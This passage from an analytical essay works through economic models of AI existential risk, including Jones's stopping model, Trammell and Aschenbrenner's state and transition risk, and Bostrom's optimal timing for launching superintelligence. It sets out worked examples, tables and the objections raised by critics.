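Jones uses an average consumption of $56,000 in this paper instead of $40,000. That would lower the value of a year of life from 6 to about 4.5 years of consumption. In the stopping model with γ = 2, this routine change in one input would raise the acceptable total risk by about half, from 4.4 to 6.7 per cent, because the society would run AI for 6.9 years instead of 4.5.

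Safety spending also affects the stopping date. If it halves the yearly hazard to 0.5 per cent, the ratio of growth to hazard doubles to 20. With γ = 2 and L starting at 6, the planner then runs AI for 11 years, and total hazard rises from 4.5 to 5.5 points. Safer AI leads this planner to take more risk overall because each point of hazard brings twice as much growth. Under a binding 10 per cent limit, total hazard cannot rise, so the improvement goes entirely into growth. With γ = 1, the allowance lasts 21 years instead of 10.5, and consumption reaches 8.2 times today's level instead of 2.9.

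## Trammell and Aschenbrenner: when standing still also uses up the allowance

Jones's planner can switch AI off and face no further risk, just as a mine owner can leave ore in the ground without losing any. That assumption fails if existing technology is dangerous. Suppose the AI systems now in use carry a hazard of 0.2 points a year. A society that stopped all new development would still use up its 10.5 points in less than 53 years, while making no further progress.

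In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, build a theory of growth and catastrophe around this possibility. They separate state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from having a technology in the world, and it grows with the time spent at that level of technology. Nuclear arsenals carry state risk because each year of keeping them brings some chance of war. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, for instance by training an AI system whose abilities nobody knows in advance. AI can bring both, since training a model may be dangerous in itself, and a finished model that can help people make weapons remains dangerous for as long as they can use it.

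Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theory counts the hazard from all human technology, so how much of the allowance a pause in AI development uses up depends on what the allowance covers. If it covers only AI, only the AI systems that already exist use it up during a pause. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses don't count against it, although they may be a reason to want AI that makes them less dangerous. An allowance for all man-made catastrophes would shrink even in a world without AI. Including natural disasters would make little difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, and at that rate 10.5 percentage points would last more than 90,000 years.

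### Time spent at each level

Let A be the level of technology, h(A) the yearly hazard at that level, and v(A) the speed at which technology advances there. A society moving at speed v spends a time of dA/v on a small step dA. Cumulative hazard can therefore be added up over levels of technology instead of over years:

H = ∫ h(A(t)) dt = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA.

The second form shows that a society moving through a stretch of technology twice as fast takes on half as much state risk there.

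Suppose technology passes through two levels and spends 20 years at each. The hazard is 0.1 points a year at the first level and 0.3 at the second, so the total risk is 8 points. If technology advances twice as fast, it spends 10 years at each level and the total is 4 points. Someone living in year 15 would be right to think that faster progress had made that year more dangerous, because the second level now starts after 10 years instead of 20, but that level also lasts half as long.

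Standing still is the worst choice in this model because the hazard stays above zero forever, so its total grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the past century, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

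Faster technological progress lowers the total hazard only if technology eventually becomes safe enough for that total to be finite. If it never does, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way. The progress also has to last. A boom that lifts technology for a few years and then fades only exposes people to a different, and possibly higher, hazard during those years.

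Whether faster progress uses more of the allowance depends on the period the allowance covers. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, the hazard is now 0.1 per cent a year and rises by 2 per cent a year. A leap forward of ten years skips a decade of hazard, which avoids 1.1 percentage points over the whole future. But over the next 15 years, the same leap raises the total hazard from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points, because the society reaches the more dangerous years sooner. A government with an allowance for only those 15 years should prefer the slower path. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the related point that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual view that the people most worried about the distant future should want the slowest progress.

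### The safest speed

Transition risk responds differently to speed. Suppose the yearly hazard from new development is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed and ζ measures how strongly the hazard depends on it. Crossing a given stretch of development takes time proportional to 1/v, so the total transition risk is proportional to v^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. Ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette are equally deadly over an hour or a year, and Jones's models of AI work the same way. If ζ is above 1, going faster raises the total risk, which could happen if hurried developers skip tests or if several new systems interact before anyone understands any of them. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk.

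Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stopping completely is always safest when all the risk is transition risk. But they point out that this doesn't make slow progress safer than fast progress, because a society that slows down still takes all the later steps that stopping would avoid.

The most interesting case combines both kinds of risk. Suppose AI has to cross a dangerous range in which technology grows by a factor of about 2.7. At a growth rate of v a year, the crossing takes 1/v years. (At 4 per cent, that is 25 years.) Existing systems carry a hazard of s a year, and new development adds cv² a year, so ζ is 2. Multiplying both by the length of the crossing gives

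H = s/v + cv.

The next table uses invented values of s = 0.002 and c = 1.25.

| Speed a year | Years to cross | State risk, points | Transition risk, points | Total, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| 2% | 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 4% | 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 16% | 6.25 | 1.25 | 20 | 21.25 |

The safest speed is √(s/c), or 4 per cent a year, and the total at that speed is 2√(sc), or 10 points. No speed can meet an allowance below 10 points. Any speed between about 2.9 and 5.5 per cent a year meets an allowance of 10.5 points.

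Below 4 per cent, the society has no reason to hold back, since moving faster brings the benefits of AI sooner and also lowers the risk. Above 4 per cent, moving faster raises the risk, and a planner who wants the benefits early would go at 5.5 per cent, using the last half point of the allowance to do so. A pause before the crossing can make it impossible to stay within the limit. If the hazard of existing systems stays the same during the pause, three years of waiting use 0.6 points, which leaves too little of the allowance for a crossing at any speed. A pause would be worthwhile only if it made the crossing safer.

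Safety measures can change the safest speed in either direction. Halving the hazard of existing systems lowers the smallest possible total to 7.1 points. It also lowers the safest speed to 2.8 per cent, because moving past those systems quickly then avoids less risk. Halving the hazard of new development also lowers the smallest possible total to 7.1 points, but it raises the safest speed to 5.7 per cent.

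Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 version generalises this trade-off. According to its abstract, the growth rate of technology that minimises risk is "typically positive" and possibly high, and below that rate there is no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business blog, they write that the safest rate can be finite when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

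The commentary goes much further and advises executives to outrun risk instead of waiting, but that doesn't follow. If the safest speed is above zero, standing still for ever isn't the safest choice, but slowing down can still reduce risk. In the example, a society moving at 8 per cent would cut its risk by a fifth if it slowed to 4 per cent.

### Why risk might rise and then fall with wealth

None of this explains why technology would ever become safe. Aschenbrenner's first answer was that people buy more safety as they get richer. Aschenbrenner (2019), in a draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, describes an economy that divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. More consumption raises the hazard and more safety goods lower it, according to

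hazard = constant × C^ε / S^β,

where C is total consumption and S the total output of safety goods.

If safety's share of resources stays fixed as the economy grows, the hazard falls towards zero when ε − β is negative and grows for ever when it is positive. If ε − β is 0.5 and the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, the hazard doubles about every 46 years.

But people need not keep the shares fixed. As in Jones's model, the richer they get, the more they value safety relative to extra consumption. Aschenbrenner writes in *securing posterity*, an article in Works in Progress, that we sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than people did a hundred years ago. A poor society therefore spends almost everything on consumption, and its risk grows with its economy. As it gets richer, it moves workers and scientists into safety until the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve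 and had already found one for pollution.

Aschenbrenner concluded that we may be living in a "time of perils", in which humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing this. Faster growth during that time raises the risk at first but improves the chance of long-term survival. But catastrophe may be unavoidable if ε is much larger than β and research quickly becomes less productive. The 2020 working paper, *Existential risk and growth*, kept the main result and the claim that even brief stagnation could do great harm. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sums up the trade-off as more risk in each year but fewer years of risk.

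The 2024 paper with Trammell replaces this economy with a simpler one. Technology makes a consumption of A possible, and a planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous products or paying for protection. The yearly hazard is

h = constant × A^α × x^β.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so new technology is always more dangerous if safety policy doesn't change. They also assume that β is larger than α, so when technology advances, the society can lower the hazard without reducing consumption by putting all the gains into safety. Finally, they assume that β is above 1, so each further sacrifice for safety lowers the hazard by less than the one before.

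The planner's rule is simple to derive. Suppose the planner relaxes safety policy enough to raise consumption by 1 per cent. People gain 1 per cent of C^(1−γ) in welfare, while the hazard rises by about β per cent, which costs β per cent of h times the value of continued survival (W). Once the planner has started to spend on safety, the two are equal on the best plan, so

h = C^(1−γ)/(βW).

With γ above 1, W eventually approaches a ceiling, and the hazard then falls whenever consumption grows. If γ is 1.5, for example, the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples.

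| Consumption curvature (γ) | Hazard in the long run | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Falls by a steady percentage a year | Above zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level | Zero |

Even under the best policy, a finite allowance can last forever only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard approaches zero, but too slowly for its total over time to stay finite. In Jones's stopping model, a γ of 1 also led to a large risk, but the risk ended when the planner switched AI off.

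When γ is above 1 and all the risk is state risk, any lasting acceleration lowers cumulative hazard. As before, it shortens the time spent at each level. Expecting faster growth can also make the planner more careful today, because a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future.

Growth also has to be fast enough, and exponential growth in technology always is. If technology grows only in proportion to a power of time, then with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central parameter values, catastrophe is eventually certain unless that power is above 5.

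### What the best policy does to the allowance

Their simulation uses a discount rate of 2 per cent, a γ of 1.5 and technology that grows by 2 per cent a year. They set the present hazard at 0.1 per cent a year, the figure Stern used for extinction. A year of life is worth four years of consumption today. This is much more plausible than the 430 years implied by Growiec and Prettner's similar formula. In the simulation, the hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines.

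Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving. The 35 per cent chance of catastrophe equals about 43 points of hazard, four times the example allowance of 10.5 points. The society uses up that allowance after roughly 70 years, even though it always follows the best policy by its own standards. A 10 per cent limit would therefore force it to give up consumption for safety much sooner than its planner wants to.

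The decline is slow, at only 0.4 per cent a year in the long run. The safety spending needed to achieve it grows until, after a century, the society gives up roughly 70 per cent of the consumption that its technology would allow. People still get richer, but their consumption eventually grows by 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent.

A more patient planner, with a lower discount rate, would face less total risk here, whereas in the mine-like schedules a lower rate only moved risk to later years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a permanent rise in technology changes safety policy in much the same way as a proportional cut in the discount rate. With their other values unchanged, replacing Nordhaus's pure rate of time preference of 1.5 per cent with Stern's 0.1 per cent would eventually lower the hazard at a given level of technology to about a ninth of what it would otherwise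 be.

Without safety policy, a brief acceleration lowers total transition risk only if ζ is below 1. Once the planner is spending on safety, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1). This is 5 with the simulation's values, so accelerating would lower the risk even with the worked example's ζ of 2. If γ were 3 instead, the threshold would be only 2.

The wider range depends on an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner question. In their model, one sacrifice of consumption makes every experiment under way safer, so running two experiments at once requires one period of sacrifice, while running them in sequence requires two. Monitoring waste water for new diseases works this way because it covers any number of laboratories, but protective equipment doesn't, since each laboratory needs its own. For AI, a system that monitors all large data centres might protect against many training runs, but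 developers have to test each new model separately for dangerous abilities. The threshold of 5 therefore seems too generous for much of the safety work on AI.

Their claim has become more careful. In the abstract of the 2024 working paper that succeeded Aschenbrenner's, the only exceptions are policy failures, or direct contributions of speed to risk, that are "sufficiently extreme". By December 2025 the central claim was that the safest growth rate is typically positive, which is easier to defend because it allows that a society may be growing too fast.

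### Does the argument apply to AI?

The time of perils may never end. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe existential risk is high usually overestimate the value of reducing it. If humanity faced a 20 per cent risk in every century, it could expect to survive about four more. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to five, still far short of a vast future. Preventing a catastrophe now has enormous value only if later centuries are much safer. A total allowance also depends on later centuries being much safer, since a 20 per cent risk adds 22 points of hazard each century, more than twice the example limit.

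According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for a time of perils but rejects its link between risk and consumption, because the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology and a society that consumes less may not be any safer from them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their newer model is robust to this criticism. In that model the hazard rises directly with technology, so the reply answers the objection as stated. But their optimism now depends on the assumption that β is larger than α. If it isn't, new technology adds danger at least as fast as the gains from it can buy safety, and catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. They adopt the assumption partly because without it speed could make no difference to survival, which isn't evidence that the assumption is true of AI.

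The model also assumes a planner who balances consumption against humanity's survival on everyone's behalf, which real governments don't do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an argument by Shulman and Thornley (2024) that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal even at an ordinary discount rate. They respond that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner, and that this benefit exists as long as policy eventually becomes good. They also insist that they aren't arguing against regulation, since growth helps largely by making regulation strict sooner.

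This answer is reasonable for dangers that develop over centuries, but much weaker if AI brings most of the danger within a few decades. In the simulation, the planner makes no sacrifices for another 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as an unattractive feature of the formula, and a slightly different formula would remove it, but wealth would still accumulate slowly at 2 per cent growth. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* who otherwise defended the model conceded that the long-term benefits never arrive if AI comes within the next 50 to 100 years.

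Another objection in the same discussion comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI. He argues that growth would speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI, because unsafe work is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. For example, doubling the resources for both might double the pace of dangerous work but make safety work only 41 per cent faster. Dangerous work that would have taken ten years would then take five, and in that time safety researchers would do only about seven years' worth of work at the old pace. The commenter who defended the model replied only that it doesn't cover such details. The same commenter gave a fuller answer to Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, who thinks that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and that slower growth would leave more time for it. The commenter answered that resources spent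 on safety matter more than time, and that extra time isn't necessarily good for a poor and reckless society. But the additional resources help only if they go to safety and can make up for the lost years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the underlying problem. Their results apply when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, and they give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety improves on a fixed timetable. In the example, safety policy reduces the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2, and humanity survives with a probability of 13.5 per cent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. Houlden similarly assumed that the hazard of AI fell by 10 per cent for each year of delay, whatever else happened. The choice of policy therefore depends largely on whether AI safety needs better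 AI to work on or just more years. If it needs years, slowing dangerous work while safety research continues is better than slowing or speeding up everything together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* likewise suggests that even a few years of favouring safer technologies could be valuable if transformative AI may come soon.

The strongest reason to doubt that speed makes AI safer is that most of its risk may be transition risk. One participant in the forum discussion started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 19 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from human causes in the next hundred years. After excluding dangers that would need new technology, the participant estimated that the risk would be between 0.3 and 4 per cent if growth stopped now. Someone replied that Ord's figure mostly reflects developments later in the century, and that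 the present risk might be only 1 per cent a century, mainly from existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate. Stopping would then reduce it only to 0.8 per cent.

The reply's figures are guesses, but they support stopping more than they undermine it. A society that stood still at 0.8 per cent a century would take about 1,300 years to use up 10.5 points. Going on would expose it to most of Ord's 19 per cent within this century. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes the same point: if risk starts low and would peak very high, staying at the low level may be better than hurrying past the peak. Standing still indefinitely would eventually lead to catastrophe, but a pause of several decades would use very little of the allowance.

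In the worked example, if existing technology carries a hazard of 0.8 points a century instead of 20, and everything else stays the same, the safest speed drops from 4 per cent a year to 0.8 per cent. The crossing then takes 125 years and uses 2 points, compared with 5.2 points at the old speed.

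## Bostrom's launch decision: waiting while the risk falls

So far, the society has spread its risk over many years of progress. But the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might use up most of the allowance at once. The main choice is then when to launch. A later launch is safer if researchers keep reducing the danger, but meanwhile everyone goes without the benefits, and some people die who might have lived to enjoy them.

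In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out which launch date would be best for people alive today. He leaves out future generations, as well as questions he considers arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to launch superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. He prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation, a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. Waiting makes sense only if a better surgeon is likely to become available soon enough.

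Bostrom's simplest model compares launching now with never launching. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would reduce everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so p can be as high as 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. As in Jones's model, longer life justifies much more risk than greater wealth does.

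### When to stop waiting

The 97 per cent figure applies only if the choice is now or never. If the society can wait, it should compare launching today with launching a little later. Suppose the launch risk p falls at a rate of κ a year, whatever the society does. Suppose also that each year of delay reduces the value of a successful launch by a proportion ω, because some people die, an unrelated disaster may strike, or the society discounts the future. If a successful launch today is worth 1, then planning to launch after t years is worth

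e^(−ωt)·(1 − p₀e^(−κt)),

where p₀ is today's launch risk. (This ignores the value of life before the launch, which is small if success brings a much longer or better life.) Waiting improves the chance of success by κp a year, and the delay costs ω(1 − p) a year. The society should launch when the two are equal, which happens at

p = ω/(ω + κ).

The next table assumes that waiting costs 1 per cent a year and that the launch risk starts at 50 per cent.

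| Yearly fall in risk (κ) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait | Wait with a 10% limit | Wait with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none | 161 years | 230 years |
| 3% | 25% | 23 years | 54 years | 77 years |
| 10% | 9.1% | 17 years | 17 years | 23 years |
| 50% | 2.0% | 6.5 years | 6.5 years | 6.5 years |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay, and if it improves quickly, a launch is soon safe enough.

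A limit on the launch risk makes the most difference when safety improves slowly. With κ at 10 per cent, a 5 per cent limit adds six years to the wait but lowers the expected value of the launch by less than 2 per cent. With κ at 1 per cent, the society has to wait 161 years even under a 10 per cent limit, and the expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.18. A launch at 9.1 per cent risk also uses 9.5 of the 10.5 points, which leaves one point for all other AI systems before and after the launch.

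### Bostrom's results

Bostrom first counts only the length of life. A person's yearly chance of dying is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, before the launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one. He then adds a 3 per cent discount rate, a doubling of the quality of life after the launch, and finally a preference for certainty, under which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The next table gives selected waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a launch risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. The last column, calculated from those times, shows the risk remaining at launch if it starts at 50 per cent.

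| What counts | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| Also discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Also better life | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| Also preference for certainty | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Discounting delays the launch when AI only lengthens life, because most of the extra years are centuries away. If AI also makes life much better, discounting can bring the launch forward, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. However good life after the launch would be, people should still wait if waiting raises their chance of getting it by enough. As that life gets better, Bostrom's formula approaches the simple rule above. With 2.5 per cent mortality and 3 per cent discounting, ω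 is 5.5 per cent, so even an infinitely good outcome justifies launching at once only if the risk is below about 34 per cent.

The optimal wait is very long only when the risk starts extremely high and falls slowly. With a 99 per cent risk that falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the optimal wait in the version with discounting is 825 years. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, so this amounts to never launching.

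In all four versions, launch comes well before the 15 years it would take for a 50 per cent risk to fall to 10 per cent. But waiting to meet the limit would harm people now alive less than the extra delay suggests. When only length of life counts, launching after 15 years instead of 9.4 lowers their life expectancy by just 4 per cent, from about 910 to 873 years.

Bostrom's constant mortality rate of 2.5 per cent a year also makes waiting look worse than it is. It gives the right average of 40 years left to live, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the next decade or two. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If mortality stayed at 0.8 per cent, the wait of 9.4 years would become about 20. The right wait is somewhere in between, because the people now alive will get older and their mortality will rise.

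Bostrom recognises that the best launch date differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward. In the version that counts only length of life, someone with ten years left would wait about four months for a 50 per cent risk to fall. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low mortality that AI is supposed to bring, so the prospect of lower mortality gives that person no reason to accept a large risk now.

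### Fast to capability, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence. Before then, they can work only with weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test the system itself and use its abilities to help with safety work, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, slower progress for perhaps a year, and eventually very little. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

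In an invented example, the launch risk is 50 per cent when the system is ready. Researchers cut it to 30 per cent in four months and to 18 per cent over the following year. It then falls by about 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. If the loss from waiting is 5.5 per cent a year, the society should launch after 16 months, when progress slows. If the loss is 1 per cent a year, it should wait a little over six years and launch at a risk of 11 per cent.

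This also explains the advice to hurry beforehand. Suppose an extra year of work with weaker systems would cut the launch risk by 5 per cent. The later burst of safety work will reduce the risk anyway, so the extra year only lowers the final risk from 18.4 to 17.5 per cent. If a year's delay reduces the value of the launch by 5.5 per cent, that gain is much too small to justify waiting.

A 10 per cent limit can reverse that advice. In the same example, the risk is still 11 per cent when progress slows to 2 per cent a year, and it takes another five and a half years to fall to 10 per cent. If the society spent about two more years on safety before the system was ready, the total delay would fall from almost 12 years to eight and a half. Hurrying to build the system makes sense only if the pause afterwards can reduce the risk enough before progress slows.

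The pause may also be dangerous. Bostrom mentions that systems close to superintelligence could help people make new weapons or destabilise politics, which would favour a shorter wait. Any such hazard is state risk, so if it added 1 point a year, a six-year pause would use 6 points of the allowance before the launch.

A medical breakthrough would favour a longer wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. One forum commenter complained that he treats this as a side case and doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are. The complaint is reasonable, since ordinary mortality is the only drawback of waiting in his first version.

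In another version, developers test the system repeatedly and launch sooner if it keeps passing. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Hardware and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so AI advances more explosively afterwards. He therefore says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

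### Objections from critics

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause". He expects Bostrom to disown the reckless conclusions when challenged, although policymakers may still act on them. In reply to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said that, all things considered, he does not hold the view that only people now alive count. He thinks it can be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. He also noted that voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now.

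This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of how the paper presents the result, because its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this depends on ignoring future people. Governments may care little about the distant future and still care about extinction. Another critic in the discussion argued that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a disaster, even if everyone now alive went on to lead a happy life.

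Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being instead of their preferences. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents'. But many people also want humanity to continue after their deaths. Extinction would frustrate that wish, so even a calculation limited to people now alive should count the wish.

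One commenter on the paper proposed a rough way to do so, by assuming that people now alive would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this fairly small sacrifice lengthens the wait from 9.4 to almost 20 years and cuts the risk at launch by about two thirds, from 19 to about 6 per cent.

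The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon normally needs the patient's agreement, but a launch exposes everyone to the risk, whether or not they agree. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority requirement would not protect the minority, but it would prevent a few developers from deciding for everyone.

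Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says the risk figure can also mean the expected fraction of people who die. A LessWrong commenter imagined killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this scores the same as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Anyone who cares even slightly about future people should prefer the certain killing to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants, yet most people would find it horrifying.

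Bostrom replied that the model only shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later versions include more of what matters. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that a lottery with a few winners produces very unequal lives. These points weaken the comparison but do not explain why a large chance of killing everyone should be acceptable. The commenter also noted that the later versions can still favour launching at high risk. For instance, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the version that counts only length of life is when the risk reaches 32 per cent.

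The same commenter wondered whether the advice would ever lead to a launch. If the society is told to wait three years, and next year's population also has 40 years left on average, it might be told to wait three years again. This worry is mistaken as long as safety improves, because the rule sets a level of risk at which to launch, and a year of progress brings the risk closer to that level. Bostrom does think a society could keep postponing for other reasons, for instance if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

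Other commenters pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few people used superintelligence to enslave everyone else. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the simple rule halves the acceptable risk. With ω at 1 per cent and κ at 10 per cent, the society would launch when the risk had fallen to 4.5 per cent instead of 9.1 per cent, seven years later.

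### Counting future people

If the aim is humanity's long-term survival, individual deaths no longer count against waiting in the same way, because new people replace those who die. The main drawback of waiting is the chance that another disaster destroys humanity first. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a simple model of this trade-off. Its rule has the same form as the one above, but ω is now the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

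If the risk from other dangers is 0.1 per cent, Stern's figure, and κ is 10 per cent, the society should launch when the launch risk falls to 1 per cent. Falling that far from 50 per cent takes 39 years. The launch would then use only about a tenth of the allowance. If the risk from other dangers were ten times as high, the society would again launch at 9.1 per cent.

Under this rule, safety work can also backfire. A government that fears for its own survival may put ω at 1 per cent a year, and so be willing to launch once the risk falls to 9.1 per cent. If a new safety technique cuts the launch risk from 20 to 5 per cent, the government will launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 1 per cent. The technique still makes the launch safer if the government would otherwise have launched at 9.1 per cent. But if it would have waited much longer, perhaps because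 it expected a treaty, the technique may increase the total risk.

*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others. But the launch risk must also fall over time. Otherwise, delay does nothing to reduce it, however high it is.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes this whole approach, arguing that the possibility of extinction doesn't justify a special framework for AI when society judges housing, medicine and even war by ordinary standards. But someone who doesn't value future generations for their own sake can still want a long wait, as the example of giving up 10 per cent of life expectancy shows. Bostrom showed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that very long delays can also be worthwhile for the sake of future people if they reduce existential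 risk.

### How fast does the risk fall?

These waiting times depend heavily on κ, but the values people use are assumptions. Bostrom tries yearly risk reductions from zero to 99 per cent and admits that the extremes may be unrealistic. Houlden assumes 10 per cent. The 12-month pause in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cuts the risk by 47 per cent, which would take about six years at Houlden's rate.

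Measuring κ would require estimates of the launch risk at two dates, and such estimates are very imprecise. Suppose the true risk falls at 10 per cent a year, and experts estimate it now and again in five years. If the ratio of their two estimates is wrong by a factor of two, they will conclude that risk is either falling at 24 per cent a year or rising at 4 per cent. Experts may also change their estimates because they have learned more about AI, even if a launch has become no safer.

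Better safety in today's systems is only indirect evidence that the launch risk is falling, because a method that controls a weak model may fail on a much stronger one. Bostrom expects a burst of progress based on what he argues researchers could do with the finished system. His argument is plausible, but nobody can check it before such a system exists. The launch risk could even rise during a delay if hardware and algorithms improve faster than safety does.

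An error in κ can have serious consequences. A society that expects the risk to fall at 10 per cent a year would plan to wait 17 years. If the risk actually falls at 1 per cent a year, it will still be 42 per cent after those 17 years. By the simple rule, the society should then have launched at the start, an alarming conclusion to base on such an uncertain number. Many people would instead find a launch at anything like 50 per cent unacceptable, and no estimate of κ can settle where to set that limit.

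### If the risk comes in many steps

A single launch cannot be spread over time, so falling risk can only be a reason to delay it. When progress comes in many small steps, falling risk can also be a reason to take more of the risk early.

Suppose the hazard of a given amount of AI progress falls at κ a year simply because time passes. (If safety improves only through deliberate research, waiting alone achieves nothing.) Let x be the amount of progress in a year, with benefit growth g, discount rate δ and benefit curvature η as in the basic schedule. One more unit of progress is worth e^(gt)·x^(−η), and one more unit of hazard buys an amount of progress that grows in proportion to e^(κt). By Hotelling's rule, the benefit of one more unit of hazard must rise at the discount rate:

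e^(gt)·x^(−η)·e^(κt) = constant × e^(δt).

Progress therefore grows at (g + κ − δ)/η a year. Yearly hazard is progress multiplied by the hazard of each unit, so it grows at this rate minus κ, which is

(g + κ(1 − η) − δ)/η.

Falling hazard always makes progress grow faster, but it leads the society to postpone using its allowance only if η is below 1. Suppose a given amount of progress becomes half as hazardous between two years, and the society takes the same risk in both. Each point of hazard then allows twice as much progress in the later year, but the last unit of progress is worth less. If η is 1, that unit is worth half as much, which exactly offsets the extra progress, so the society has no reason to move any risk. If η is 2, the unit is worth a quarter as much, so a point of hazard does more good in the earlier year. If η is 0.5, the unit keeps 71 per cent of its value, so the society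 should move some risk to the later year.

The next table uses a discount rate of 5 per cent, no benefit growth and a κ of 4 per cent.

| Benefit curvature (η) | Yearly change in hazard | Half of the allowance spent after | The same if hazard per unit never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6% | 11.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 1 | −5% | 13.9 years | 13.9 years |
| 2 | −4.5% | 15.4 years | 27.7 years |

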